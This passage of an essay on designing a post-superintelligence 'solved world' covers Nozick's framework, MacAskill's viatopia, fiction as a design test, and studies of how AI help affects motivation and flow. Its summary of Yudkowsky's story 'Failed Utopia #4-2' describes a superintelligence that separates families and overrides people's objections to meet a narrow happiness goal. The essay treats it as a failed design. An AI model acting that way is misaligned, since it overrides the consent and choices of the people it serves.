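For most zones, a safe word is the best rule, because a climb with one is still difficult and frightening. Few climbers today would say that carrying a radio makes their ascent fake. Alexander calls it a "tough question" whether zones without a safe word should be legal. It would be difficult to refuse a healthy adult who had waited a year, still wanted to go and had nobody depending on her. But her friends might have expected to know her for thousands of years, so they would have good reason to try to talk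 her out of it.

Alexander also wonders about zones that erase knowledge, so that a believer could recover blind faith or a weightlifter could train without understanding genetics. A safe word would be useless to visitors who, like his Napoleon, had forgotten the outside world. Before they entered, they could choose a friend to watch over them and decide when to bring them out.

### Children born inside

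Alexander asks whether utopia would have its own Amish, who would give up bliss for heavy farm labour and go hungry if the corn didn't grow. Adults who moved there could sign whatever waiver the designer required, but any children born there would not have agreed to those conditions.

In *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, Norton (2021) accepts that some ways of living well conflict with liberal principles. But where a group refuses medical care, Norton supports intervening to protect children and anyone else who can't make an informed choice. By the same principle, machines should feed and treat the girl even if her parents had chosen to live without that help. The farm would then be less of a real struggle for her parents, since they would know she could not starve. They could hardly object, because the alternative is to risk her life to make their own lives more meaningful.

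Her education is a harder problem. To decide at eighteen whether to stay, she must know that other ways of life exist and roughly what they are like. In an ordinary farming zone, a visiting teacher could tell her. But nobody should have children in a zone where the adults have erased their own knowledge of utopia, because one well-informed teenager could ruin the illusion for all of them, and keeping her ignorant would make her a prisoner.

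### An archipelago of communities

Communities could also differ in many ways besides danger. Alexander described a world of such communities in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), published on Slate Star Codex. A wizard reveals a new archipelago and gives a free ship to any group large enough to start a self-sustaining colony. Conservatives start communities based on virtue, capitalists start ones without business regulations, and people who badly want to lose weight start ones where nobody may leave an open box of doughnuts in the doctors' lounge.

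Alexander was on a diet, and whenever a colleague left a box of doughnuts open, he knew he would take at least one. Telling him that he was free to refuse didn't help. He doesn't propose a general ban, but people who all want to live without open boxes of doughnuts can get rid of them without depriving anybody else. In a solved world, a town of cabinetmakers could similarly agree to keep out furniture-making machines so that none of them would have to keep refusing one.

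A central government called UniGov keeps the communities from attacking one another, polluting in ways that harm the rest or broadcasting to communities that don't want to listen. It also gives anyone who wants to leave a free ticket out. Alexander's example is an atheist lesbian who grows up in a conservative Christian community. UniGov requires every child to take a class about the other communities and how to contact the nearest UniGov representative, so she knows she can leave. If she has no particular community in mind, she can go to the capital, which admits everyone.

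### Nozick's framework and the right to leave

Alexander notes that Robert Nozick, who also invented the experience machine, had proposed something similar. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick asked readers to imagine the world they would most like to live in, including its people. Those people can imagine worlds of their own and move there. If you imagine a world where everyone obeys you, they will probably leave. A world is stable only if none of its inhabitants can imagine another that they would prefer to live in and think would last.

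Thousand Nations' *Robert Nozick’s Framework For Utopia* (2009) identifies two important assumptions in this model: people lose nothing by leaving a world, and creating one takes no effort or resources. A superintelligence would make both more realistic, since it could build an island and move you there overnight. But it couldn't take your friends along if they preferred to stay. If Bostrom is right that relationships are among the likelier places for purpose to survive, losing them might be the greatest drawback of leaving, however easy the move.

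Nozick also concluded that everyone in a stable world receives exactly what they contribute to it, because no world would admit a person who took more than they gave. If machines produced everything, people would have little to offer one another except their company, and someone whom nobody liked might not get in anywhere. Alexander's capital solves this problem because it has to let them in.

Nobody can move between imaginary worlds, so Nozick proposed a framework in which people form communities voluntarily and can leave them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains that he based this partly on how little anyone knows about which communities suit people best. He imagined cavemen planning the best possible society for all time, and asked whether our reasons for smiling at them also apply to us. In his framework, people discover what suits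 them by trying different communities, and communities change to keep their members. Anyone may try to persuade, but not force, others to join their utopia.

A way of life doesn't have to be popular to survive in such a framework. Nozick noted that about 6% of Israeli adults in the 1970s had chosen to live on a kibbutz, a collective farming community. He took this as a sign that few people would choose socialism, but the kibbutzim still existed for those who wanted them. Laborious or dangerous communities could also exist for a small minority. People might not have to pick one community for life. A reader of A Thousand Nations said they would like to try several utopias, which would be easy for someone who lived for ten thousand years.

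But a guaranteed right to leave lets people end the hardship whenever they choose. A farmer whose crop fails can go to UniGov and have dinner in the capital, so he is hungry only as long as he chooses. A designer can't solve this by making people wait before they leave, because the delay would also trap a battered wife or a frightened teenager. Norton argues that leaving must be a real option, and that people therefore need an education and some other way to support themselves. On this view, communities can offer hard work and strict rules but not inescapable hunger. That is probably enough for most people who want a harder life, since many Amish people stay in their communities even though a supermarket is a short drive away.

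Someone powerful also has to protect the right to leave. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* reports that the political theorist Chandran Kukathas denies Nozick's claim that his framework is equivalent to a minimal state. The archipelago gives Kukathas some support. Alexander says UniGov does very little, but it collects taxes, enforces strict laws on raising children and burns down the city of any community that tries to stop people from leaving. A superintelligence could be much gentler, but it would still need more power than any community.

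### Whether to settle the rules early

Nozick's question about the cavemen applies to anyone who writes permanent rules for a solved world. The philosopher William MacAskill thinks people should put off the final decision. His essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) uses the word for an intermediate society that is on course for a nearly ideal future, even if nobody yet knows what that future should be. He compares it to a teenager who doesn't know what to do with her life but gets a good education, and to lost adventurers who climb to higher ground to look around.

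MacAskill argues against aiming directly at an ideal society, because past generations were confident in their ideals and their descendants found obvious faults in them. He also thinks it isn't enough to solve the most urgent problems one by one, because superintelligence will cause many huge problems at once and people will need some way to decide which matter most. He and Toby Ord earlier proposed a "long reflection", a stable period in which people are safe from catastrophe and can debate what a good life is. He now regards this as one possible form of viatopia.

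MacAskill thinks that small improvements to the future could be extremely valuable. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* says that, if humanity survives, raising the value of its future from 10% to 12.5% would be as good as removing every risk to its survival. This is correct if the chance of not surviving is 20%, because the expected value is then 80% of 10%, or 8%, and either change would raise it to 10%. If a slightly better future is worth so much, being able to correct a bad design is also very valuable.

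This favours starting with restrictions that people can lift later. If a society bans binding waivers and then allows them a century later, most of the climbers who wanted one would still be alive to sign it, but a society that allows them from the start can't bring back the people who die. The same argument supports blocking access to the most dangerous brain edits at first. The delay would be a real loss for people who want those things now, but a bearable one if they expect to live for ten thousand years.

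Communities with different rules would also help people learn what works before they commit. Charbel Raphael recommends combining small "mini-topias" with viatopia as a shared culture, and asks anyone who builds a superintelligence to avoid irreversible lock-in. But even an arrangement for keeping options open needs some fixed rules. MacAskill's list of what viatopia might need includes enough stability that nobody can easily overturn it. In the archipelago, the fixed rules would include the right to leave and the compulsory class for children, which a community won't consider neutral if it believes leaving will damn its children.

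In Forethought's newsletter, one of MacAskill's readers suggested viatopia "all the way down", meaning a society that never gives a final answer to how people should live. It could keep correcting its mistakes, but people who expect to live for thousands of years would still need to know which rules they could rely on when making long-term plans. Another reader doubted that the public would be willing to slow down, and asked how AI companies and everyone else could agree before irreversible changes begin. If they can't, the companies may make some of the permanent choices themselves.

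## Testing a design by describing a life inside it

Before setting the rules of a solved world, a designer can easily test them by describing an invented person's life under them. Yudkowsky wrote *31 Laws of Fun* as advice for authors, but much of it also works as a procedure for finding faults in a design.

To test the town of cabinetmakers who keep out furniture-making machines, a designer could invent a woman who moved there forty years ago and describe one of her ordinary Tuesdays hour by hour. Her first week would show only how it felt to arrive. The day should occupy her hands and senses as well as her mind. The designer then crosses out everything a machine did for her and everything she did with a tool she couldn't have built. If she spent the morning sawing and planing, plenty is left, but if she only approved drawings, the design needs more work.

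The next question is what could go wrong. A good world has few villains and few victims to rescue, so Yudkowsky tells authors to find something less awful for their characters to care about. Instead of an invasion, the problem could be a cabinet that won't be ready for a friend's wedding. The friend also helps show who else matters to the character. Yudkowsky adds that life never becomes boringly easy for characters who can make things difficult for each other, and a stubborn workshop partner could do that for decades.

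Finally, the tester can compare this Tuesday with one ten years earlier and one ten years later. If the three could be shuffled without anyone noticing, her life has stopped developing. Yudkowsky makes the same complaint about playing one superb video game after another, because the episodes have no long-term consequences. A reader objected that players can learn from each game, talk about it afterwards and play with other people. That objection is fair, and it gives the tester something specific to look for, such as a skill or a friendship that carries over from one episode to the next.

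### A machine that wanted people to be happy

Yudkowsky described a bad design in *Failed Utopia #4-2*, a short story from January 2009. Stephen Grass wakes in a stone cell on Mars. His wedding ring is gone, and the fingertip he lost in an accident long ago is back. He shares the cell with the most beautiful woman he has ever seen, who came into existence five minutes earlier, and a withered figure that turns out to be a superintelligence.

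The machine's programmer had given it one goal, that people should be happy, along with 107 precautions. It must never want to lie, arrange people's lives or tamper with their minds. The machine concluded that men and women can't make each other as happy as possible, because what each sex wants is too different from what the other is like. It couldn't alter their minds to fix this, so it sent all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere far away, and created ideal partners for both.

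The machine expects everyone to be considerably happier after about a week. It knows that people would never have chosen this goal if they had foreseen the consequences, but nobody programmed it to care. Another precaution makes it die once 90% of humanity has asked it to. When the machine tells Stephen this, 89.8% have asked. Moments later it vanishes, leaving the new world in place.

This world meets a surprising number of Yudkowsky's requirements. The machine changed the environment but left minds alone. The men no longer age, their injuries heal, and guards in the air prevent lethal violence, so the penalties for mistakes are fairly mild. Food is easy to gather, but there is no industry, so the men have decades of work ahead of them rebuilding science and technology with their own hands and brains. No powerful being remains to overshadow them. The new partners are conscious, unlike Yudkowsky's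 catgirls.

The design fails badly on relationships with other people. Stephen has lost his wife Helen, his daughter Lisa and every other woman he knew, and in exchange he has a partner the machine made to suit him. *31 Laws of Fun* accepts that men's and women's desires don't match very well, but recommends nudging those desires closer together so that couples can solve the problem themselves. The machine instead removed the problem by ending the marriages. Stephen had no say in this, and when he protests, the machine tells him it can already predict every argument he will make.

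The story ends with Stephen vomiting on the new grass, minutes after hearing what has happened. Judging his new world by that moment of bad news is the tired peasant's mistake in reverse. Ten years later, Stephen might be a contented man who smelts iron in the mornings and eats cake for lunch, so a good ordinary day isn't enough for a design to pass. As with Peer, it also matters what he cared about before and whether he agreed to give it up. Stephen would have refused, and a machine that respected his wishes would have left him with Helen.

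Readers didn't react as Yudkowsky expected. Several thought the new world was good enough or even an amazing improvement, and he wondered how bad he would have to make a utopia before people stopped defending it. Others asked what had happened to people he had left out, such as gay people and children, and one remarked that a five-year-old would have asked about friends of the opposite sex. Roughly a tenth of humanity was under five in 2009, so 89.8% is nearly everyone old enough to ask for anything, and one reader concluded that the machine must have done something far worse that the story doesn't show.

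Yudkowsky wrote the story in one night, so these gaps are probably oversights. They are still a good argument for testing designs with fiction. A reader who has met a father separated from his daughter asks almost at once who is looking after the children, a question that may never occur to someone reading a list of 107 precautions.

In *Should we automate discussion about utopia?*, the blogger croissanthology lists splitting the sexes among the things utopia should avoid, and notes that people write such proposals in reaction to somebody else's utopia. Each bad story can add a prohibition in this way, but Stephen's machine already had 107, and a 108th might only have led it to search for another gap.

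### Why happy worlds seem lifeless

Orwell published his essay on dull utopias in the left-wing weekly *Tribune* in December 1943 under the pseudonym John Freeman (1943). He thought the Cratchits, the poor family in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, sounded happy because for once they had enough to eat, while the citizens of William Morris's utopian novel *News from Nowhere* did not sound happy. H. G. Wells's utopias have abolished hunger, but Orwell doubted that anyone wanted to live in one. He concluded that people can describe happiness, and perhaps imagine it, only by contrast. For example, medieval songs about spring were joyful because spring brought fresh meat and vegetables after months of salt pork. He compared utopian writers to a man with toothache who thinks happiness consists in not having toothache.

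This explains the books better than it explains life. Children who have never gone hungry still enjoy a birthday tea. In *Serious Stories* (2009), Yudkowsky mentions people born unable to feel pain, and says he has never heard that they find ordinary pleasures inadequate. That is weak evidence, since he hadn't studied them. A good world would also have its own contrasts. The cabinetmaker can be hungry before dinner, and a drawer that slides properly is more satisfying after three that stuck.

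Orwell would have seen little use in the test. He thought socialists were really aiming at human brotherhood, and that trying to foresee the details only confused matters. In 1943, when homeless children were searching for food in ruined German cities, people could do a great deal of good without deciding how anyone would spend an ordinary day. In a solved world that work is over, so its designer has to work out the details. Orwell also thought that unappealing utopias had political effects, and that fascism came partly from a wish to escape a world that was too rational and too comfortable. If so, a society could be good to live in and still lose support because it sounded dreadful.

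In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, the writer Holden Karnofsky reports surveying several hundred people about various utopias, none of which averaged as high as 4 out of 5. He thinks such worlds tend to sound dull, homogeneous and alien. They sound dull partly because people form friendships by struggling through things together and often joke at someone's expense. His example is *Walden Two*, a novel about a community whose members work four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on art, chess and tennis. Almost every sentence of the summary he quotes describes an improvement, yet he pictures fake smiles and people playing tennis half-heartedly while wondering what it is all for.

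The most popular world in the survey let people do whatever they liked as long as they didn't interfere with anyone else. Karnofsky points out that such a world is hard to picture, so it doesn't excite anyone much. If an author adds details, readers start to feel that everybody has to live that way. In *Actually possible*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) similarly divides utopias into concrete ones, which look too much like the present, and sublime ones, which stress that perfection is beyond our understanding and can lose their substance. He suggests starting from the best moments of life so far and imagining further in the same direction. This could make the sublime kind easier to feel, but it doesn't describe an ordinary day there.

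An average score is also a poor way to judge worlds that people could choose between. Suppose half of those surveyed give a strict farming village 5 and the other half give it 2. Its average is 3.5, lower than the 4 that everybody gives a bland suburb. But in an archipelago of communities, the people who gave the village 2 don't have to live there, and it is the better choice for the rest. An author can keep a utopia from seeming uniform by describing several people who would hate each other's lives.

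Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* contains plenty of fiction, but Alexander complains in his *Book Review* that none of it takes place in a deep utopia. The characters attend Bostrom's lectures, and the stories within the book concern a fox who wants to improve the world and a space heater that inherits a fortune. Alexander calls the ability to write a story set in a deep utopia a fair "Near Mode" test, one that makes people think about concrete details instead of abstractions. He isn't sure he could write one himself. He can imagine sports, communities and rituals, but not how all the parts of a world without limitations would interact.

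The complaint is a good one because Bostrom can give an example of each defence against futility without showing that one person could combine them into a life. Alexander's doubts about his own ability are much weaker evidence against the design. A novelist in 1750 could hardly have written a convincing comedy about an office, but people can still enjoy working in one.

### Worlds that shock their authors

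Authors also spoil their utopias by using them to prove themselves right. In *Building Weirdtopia* (2009), Yudkowsky observes that a libertarian can read about a free-market paradise or a nightmare of regulation and keep the same opinions after either. He suggests writing a utopia and a dystopia, then inventing a "weirdtopia" that fits neither. For fun theory, the weirdtopia has to be at least arguably better than the utopia.

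His worked example is science. In the utopia, most people have the equivalent of a degree and scientists are as famous as rock stars. In the weirdtopia, science is secret, so that nobody spoils the surprises, and groups of researchers put newcomers through fearsome initiation rituals. Someone you meet may know only very basic science but, like you, will have made revolutionary discoveries that you can't discuss with each other.

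Today this secrecy would kill people, because doctors depend on published research. In a solved world, machines could provide the medicine, and the secrecy would protect the pleasure of finding things out for yourself. But the design looks weaker when we ask who else matters in that life. One reader said that, for them, the point of finding things out was to share them later. A physicist who couldn't talk about the stars at dinner might feel lonelier than one who had read the answer in a textbook.

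According to *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky came up with secret science while trying to write a story. He wanted to invent a better world in which he would feel as out of place as Benjamin Franklin would in ours, so he added any arguably good idea that offended him. To his surprise, he began to like the world he was inventing. He came to suspect that his earlier proposals, with their voluntary arrangements and clearly marked exits, were good news for people in constant danger but less suited to the daily lives of people who weren't afraid.

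His conversion is only slight evidence that the new world was better. He had spent a long time imagining it, and says he had to try hard not to let it draw him in. He also warns that most possible changes make things worse. He couldn't think of a second world that shocked him as much.

Readers who tried the exercise struggled too, and Yudkowsky told them that most of their entries were ordinary science fiction or plain utopias and dystopias. He liked one entry in which the president is a randomly chosen citizen who never finds out. Officials follow the president for a year and later put into effect anything the president said that resembled a decree. The idea is funny, but the president has no chance to use judgement, and the other citizens can't argue with someone they can't identify. The exercise helps an author find designs they would otherwise never consider, but the author still has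 to ask the same questions about an ordinary life in each one.

### When a good world makes a bad story

Guides to writing fiction usually insist on conflict. *Serious Stories* quotes the novelist Orson Scott Card's remark that stories are "about people's pain", and Jack Bickham's rule that every scene must end in disaster. When he was younger, Yudkowsky thought this excused authors who avoided describing a good future. He pictured AI as a genie that would remove any problem, and he couldn't think of a story set in a world with one. Later he decided that he should have taken that failure as a warning. Characters who can wish away every difficulty have nothing to do, and people living in such a world would have the same problem.

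The warning can also be a false alarm, because stories and lives have to meet different standards. *Romeo and Juliet* is a great play about two lives that nobody should want. Most people go for years without anyone trying to kill them and don't feel that anything is missing. Yudkowsky adds that writers have to exaggerate feelings to affect readers, and that happiness may be harder to exaggerate than misery. A quiet, contented marriage could therefore be wonderful to live in but have little effect on readers of a novel.

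He suggests that stories may need striving rather than pain, and that someone might test this. P. G. Wodehouse's comedies give the idea some support, because his heroes rarely face anything worse than marrying the wrong person, and readers still want to know how they will escape. If striving is enough, authors can write about worlds with very mild penalties.

Some designs can't pass this test with present-day readers. Yudkowsky holds that fiction can't be about painless lives, so Pearce's world would fail however good it was, and Hill's serene souls would do little better. Yudkowsky preferred what he called the path of courage, a world that still had broken legs and broken hearts but no broken people. He admitted that he might just be afraid of the bigger change. He also wondered whether a child who grew up there, and had never known cancer or slavery, would want to abolish heartbreak next.

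A tester therefore needs to find out why a story failed. If the heroine could end every difficulty by asking a machine and has no reason not to, the fault is in the design, and a better writer can't fix it. If she has plenty to do and readers are still bored, they could describe a good ordinary day from their own lives in the same style. If that is just as dull, their boredom is very weak evidence about utopia. Shock is harder to interpret, since it may only be horror at progress, like Franklin's.

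A successful story shows that at least one life in the proposed world makes sense and appeals to somebody. It doesn't show that anyone could build that world, or that the other inhabitants are as lucky as the main character. A novel about Napoleon, for example, can be thrilling and leave out the peasants. A writer can address this by retelling the story from the point of view of someone the first version neglected. After publishing *Failed Utopia #4-2*, Yudkowsky wondered whether women would have defended a companion story about Helen and her made-to-order partner as readily as some readers defended Stephen's world. He could also have written one about Lisa, who lost her father and was presumably too young to be consoled by a perfect partner.

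## Testing a design against evidence from today

A novelist decides how the characters feel about their world, so a designer can't learn from a story how real people would respond to it. Nobody has lived in a solved world, but some people already practise skills at which machines beat everyone. Others work beside a machine that could finish the job for them, play online games that have become easier, or have won enough money to worry less about the rent. Each group has lost only one kind of difficulty, so the evidence is incomplete.

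### Chess and Go after the machines won

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and today a program on a phone can beat any human. People still play chess, and Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million registered members at the end of 2022. Many of those accounts are abandoned, and the pandemic and a popular television drama about a chess prodigy brought in many newcomers, so the figure doesn't show that machines helped chess. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people give up a game once a machine can win it. Go is harder to judge because, in Japan, it had been losing players for decades before a machine mastered it, so a further fall there would be weak evidence about the effect of AI.

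Professional Go players have played better since programs began beating them. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a program stronger than any human, to find the best move in each position and to estimate how often each move would lead to a win. If the program's choice would win 55% of the time and the player's 52%, the player's move scored 97 out of 100. On this measure, professionals improved comparatively little in the first 66 years. Their moves became much better after Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a world champion in March 2016 and similar programs followed in 2017.

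Go players also became more adventurous. After 2016, the first move that made a game different from every earlier game in the study's records tended to come sooner. Before AlphaGo, these new moves scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, the gap was about 0.09 points.

Memorising the machine's moves probably doesn't explain all of the players' improvement. About 60% of the human moves differed from the program's choice, and those improved too. So did moves after the twentieth, by which point 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before. Players also replied better when an opponent had just departed from the machine's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would not have helped.

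This is encouraging for a designer who worries about novelty. A machine far better than people at Go still left them new things to find in the game, and it may have shown them parts they had been avoiding. It also helped as a violin teacher does, since professionals could study with it between games but had to play without it. However, the researchers measured the quality of the first 60 moves, not whether anyone enjoyed making them. They also couldn't rerun the period without AlphaGo, so something else may have contributed to the improvement.

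AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Shin and colleagues quote him as saying that year that the program had made him realise he must study Go more. He retired in November 2019 and told the news agency Yonhap that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". Keeping machines out of tournaments couldn't help him, because he had wanted to be better than everyone and everything.

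An ordinary club player lost much less than Lee did, because thousands of people could already beat her and she had never expected to be the best. Lee's retirement is good evidence that losing first place can take away somebody's reason to play. But many other leading professionals carried on, so we can't judge from his case alone how often this happens.

### A hobby that lost its scoreboard

A more recent case went worse. Video game decompilers reconstruct readable source code from a finished game, which lets people study the game, repair it or run it on new machines. A game of moderate size used to take a group of volunteers years. The website decomp.dev tracked the progress of hundreds of these projects. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reports that the site's administrator announced its closure on 15 October 2026, saying that AI had broken "the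 community aspect of decompilation".

The administrator, Luke Street, had built the site to make slow work feel like a game. Watching the figure rise kept people motivated when every fraction of a percent took real effort. Once AI could do the work, some people ran it just to raise the figure, and Street called the result "a hollow numbers game".

Street thought AI could greatly speed up the work if people guided it and checked the results, and he didn't blame the technology itself. His main complaint, according to VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026), was that outsiders copied unfinished projects and had AI "finish" them without contributing to the originals. Others rushed out barely working versions of a game while the volunteers were still decompiling it. Street said the volunteers loved these games and wanted to understand how they worked, whereas many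 newcomers didn't understand the code they were releasing.

"Closing" is a little too strong. The site decomp.dev removed its public index and stopped accepting new projects, but existing projects kept their own pages and past data (Kicevski, 2026, *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community*). People can still decompile games, but they have lost a shared scoreboard that meant something.

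Chess probably survived better because its players want to beat each other themselves, and a game that a machine played for them wouldn't count. When a game ends, they can also start another. People who decompiled video games wanted the readable code as well as the fun of working it out together, and a machine can supply the code. A video game also needs decompiling only once, so when somebody publishes the result, the shared project is over for everyone. The same is true of the open mathematics problems that AI solved that month.

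Unlike chess tournaments, which ban computer help and try to catch people who use it, the decompilers also had no common rule about machines. Some projects refused AI for legal or ethical reasons, while others welcomed it, and Street, a lone hobbyist, couldn't enforce standards across hundreds of projects. The people who used AI to raise the numbers were not quite cheats in Suits's sense, because the community had never agreed on a rule for them to break.

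A designer could address both problems. A superintelligence could give each group its own new puzzle, and groups that wanted to exclude machines could compete on a separate scoreboard with a reliable referee. These measures wouldn't satisfy a volunteer who wanted to rescue the code of a particular game she loved as a child. The evidence also comes from only one website, and two months is too short to tell whether its community will recover.

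### Whether help makes people lose interest

The volunteers had been doing the work by hand, and they saw strangers use AI to do it. Most people now face the same temptation in private, when they could have a chatbot write a dull email. Psychologists have begun to test how people feel about their next task after they let a chatbot do one for them.

*AI can immediately boost worker productivity* (Braun, 2025) describes four experiments that Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues ran with about 3,500 people. The participants did ordinary office tasks, such as drafting an email or a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and then did the second alone, while others did both alone. After switching from ChatGPT to working alone, people reported an 11% fall in intrinsic motivation, meaning interest in the task for its own sake, and a 20% rise in boredom. The researchers attributed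 this to people feeling less connected to work they hadn't fully controlled.

Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* reports a newer experiment in which about 270 professionals did a writing task by hand, by developing their own ideas with AI, or by copying out what the AI wrote. The copiers' enjoyment and satisfaction were up to 29% higher than those of people who wrote by hand, but they felt nearly 20% less ownership of the result and found the work about 10% less meaningful.

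Everyone then did a second task by hand. Those who had copied the first time were 21% less satisfied with their results than people who had written by hand both times, and they still had less confidence in their abilities. People who had developed ideas with the AI mostly avoided the drop. *Beyond Performance* (Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues, 2026), a study of 408 people, also found that AI use reduced meaning and ownership, though less so for people who were very satisfied with their jobs.

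The copiers' pleasure should worry a designer who plans to let people find out for themselves how much help they want. Someone who tries a machine for a day may accurately report that she liked it and still be less content when she next does something herself. Part of that drop in contentment could be due to contrast, since writing a report by hand feels worse just after a machine has written one for you. The experiment took only 20 to 30 minutes, so it can't distinguish a brief contrast from a lasting loss of interest.

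*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) measured what people did as well as how they felt. In the first experiment, people worked through 12 fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the assistant solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% for people who had never had it.

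That comparison was biased against the AI. The researchers had excluded anyone who got fewer than three of the first 12 problems right, but people with the assistant could pass this test by copying its answers. The test and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and 6 of the 191 who had the assistant, so the group with the assistant probably kept more people who were bad at fractions.

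The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI appeared, which left 585 people. The gap was much smaller. People who had had access to the assistant solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the others. They skipped 10%, compared with 7% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The results varied a lot with how people said they had used the assistant.

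| How people worked before the final problems | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Had no assistant | 77% | 7% |
| Mainly asked it for answers | 65% | 13% |
| Asked it for hints or explanations | 76% | 5% |
| Had it but didn't use it | 89% | 7% |

These results don't establish that hints are harmless or that ignoring a shortcut makes people stronger, because people chose how to use the assistant and the groups may have differed from the start. The groups did about equally well on the test beforehand, but it had only three easy problems and may not have shown who was good at fractions. The 37 people who ignored the assistant had something like Yudkowsky's side corridor in view the whole time, and they showed no sign that it had spoiled the problems for them.

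Liu and colleagues suggest that people gave up more often because the AI had taught them to expect immediate answers. They may also have stopped seeing the point. Nobody needed the answers, and people were paid the same whether they solved the fractions or skipped them. Someone who has just watched a machine do twelve sums in a few seconds could sensibly decline to do the thirteenth by hand. If that is why people skipped, more willpower wouldn't help, and a designer would have to give them a reason to do the sum themselves. The same would be true of almost every practical task in a solved world, where machines could do it for them.

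### Help that raises motivation

In classrooms, however, students who learned with AI were on average 0.76 standard deviations more motivated than those who learned without it. This estimate comes from *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which combined 42 controlled studies of 6,059 students in total. If motivation follows a bell curve, a difference of this size would put the average student with AI ahead of about 78% of the students without it.

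Results varied so much across the studies that the average is a poor guide to any one classroom. The researchers estimate that the true effect in a new setting could be anywhere from −0.69 to 2.22. If these effects follow a bell curve, AI would lower motivation in roughly one setting in seven. The benefit was largest in language courses and close to zero in the three comparisons from science.

These results are more compatible with the office experiments than they seem. A student who practises Spanish with a chatbot still has to speak Spanish, whereas a manager who pastes in a performance review written by AI has nothing left to do. Fang and colleagues also compared students at the end of a course that used AI, while the other experiments measured people just after they lost access to it. Students could enjoy learning with AI and still be unhappy when it is taken away.

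Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, studied how much of a task people need to keep. They had 285 students write a 1,000-word story alone one day and another with ChatGPT the next. For the story with ChatGPT, one group could only approve or reject what the AI wrote. A second group thought up and outlined the story and left the drafting to the AI, and a third worked with the AI throughout.

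The students who only gave approval had the worst results. Their rating of how well the process let them achieve what they wanted fell from 5.10 to 4.31 out of 7, and one student was "far from proud" of the story. The other two groups expressed more pride, at about the same level as each other. This suggests that people can hand over a large part of a task and still feel the result is theirs, as long as they make some of the decisions that shape it.

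The evidence for satisfaction is weaker than the evidence for pride, because the groups no longer differed reliably in satisfaction once the researchers adjusted for how each student had felt on the first day. The researchers also told the first group not to contribute any ideas, which is a stricter rule than most real work imposes, and ChatGPT 3.5 was already an old model. A better model would write better stories, but it probably wouldn't make students prouder of stories they had only approved.

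How much of a task a machine takes over seems to matter more for design than whether it helps at all. A superintelligence could offer hints before answers and leave people the decisions they care about most, but it would have to find out which those are for each person. One cook wants to invent the menu and have a machine peel the onions, while another likes peeling onions because it lets her think about something else.

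### How hard people like things to be

Psychologists who study which challenges suit people often ask about flow, which *A Scoping Review of Flow Research* describes as deep and gratifying absorption in a challenge that people feel able to meet. In the original theory, flow occurs whenever a person's skill matches the difficulty of the task. In later versions, both must also be high, since few people become absorbed in easy tasks that take little skill.

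Carlton Fong and colleagues' 2015 meta-analysis of 28 studies found a moderate link between flow and the balance of challenge and skill. Clear goals and a sense of control were linked to flow about as strongly, so setting the difficulty correctly isn't enough. Much of this research also relies on people's own ratings of how absorbed they were and how well the task suited them, and someone who enjoyed herself may rate both highly.

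Individual studies mostly show that very easy tasks absorb people less. In *Measuring Optimal Reading Experiences*, readers reported the most overall flow when a text was neither too easy nor too hard. This pattern was barely statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers looked at absorption separately. *Optimal Experience and Personal Growth* supports the later versions of flow theory. Its 134 Greek participants rated flow at an average of 3.98 out of 5 for activities with high challenge and high skill, compared with 3.50 for activities with high challenge and low skill. The 153 Italian participants showed a smaller difference in the same direction.

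How people feel about a challenge may matter more than its level. Corcos (2018), in *Being enjoyably challenged is the key to an enjoyable gaming experience*, asked players of a shooting game how hard they found it and how much they enjoyed the challenge. Their enjoyment of the challenge explained their experience better than the difficulty did. This result is unsurprising, but it counts against setting one difficulty for everybody.

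Another experiment is relevant to how fast a life has to improve. In *Flow Experiences During Visuomotor Skill Acquisition*, nine people played a steering game over two weeks, and the game got harder as they got better. Their average flow was 5.1 out of 7 and didn't rise reliably as their skill grew. Flow depended more on whether they were doing better or worse than expected from their past progress.

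The sample was very small, with nine people playing one game, and nobody played a version with the wrong difficulty for comparison. But the result suggests that absorption doesn't require ever greater feats. A beginner and an expert can be equally absorbed if each has a suitable task, so a designer might not need to supply the 2% annual growth that would exhaust the universe. The result also gives some support to the complaint about perfectly predictable weightlifting, because a lifter whose computer always predicts the lift correctly can never do better than expected.

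*A computational theory of the subjective experience of flow* offers a different explanation. It proposes that people feel flow when their actions and the results carry a lot of information about each other, and it doesn't treat the balance of skill and challenge as basic. Suppose you win a prize whenever you hit a target and nothing when you miss. If you hit half the time, an observer who learns whether you hit gains one bit of information about whether you won, the most that a yes-or-no result can carry. If you hit nine times out of ten, she gains only about 0.47 bits, because she already expected you to win. If you get the prize whether you hit or miss, she gains no information.

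Five experiments, mostly with simple tile games, tested this by asking players how immersive and engaging each game was. Players became more absorbed when their actions and the results were more closely linked in this way, and how difficult they rated the games didn't explain the difference.

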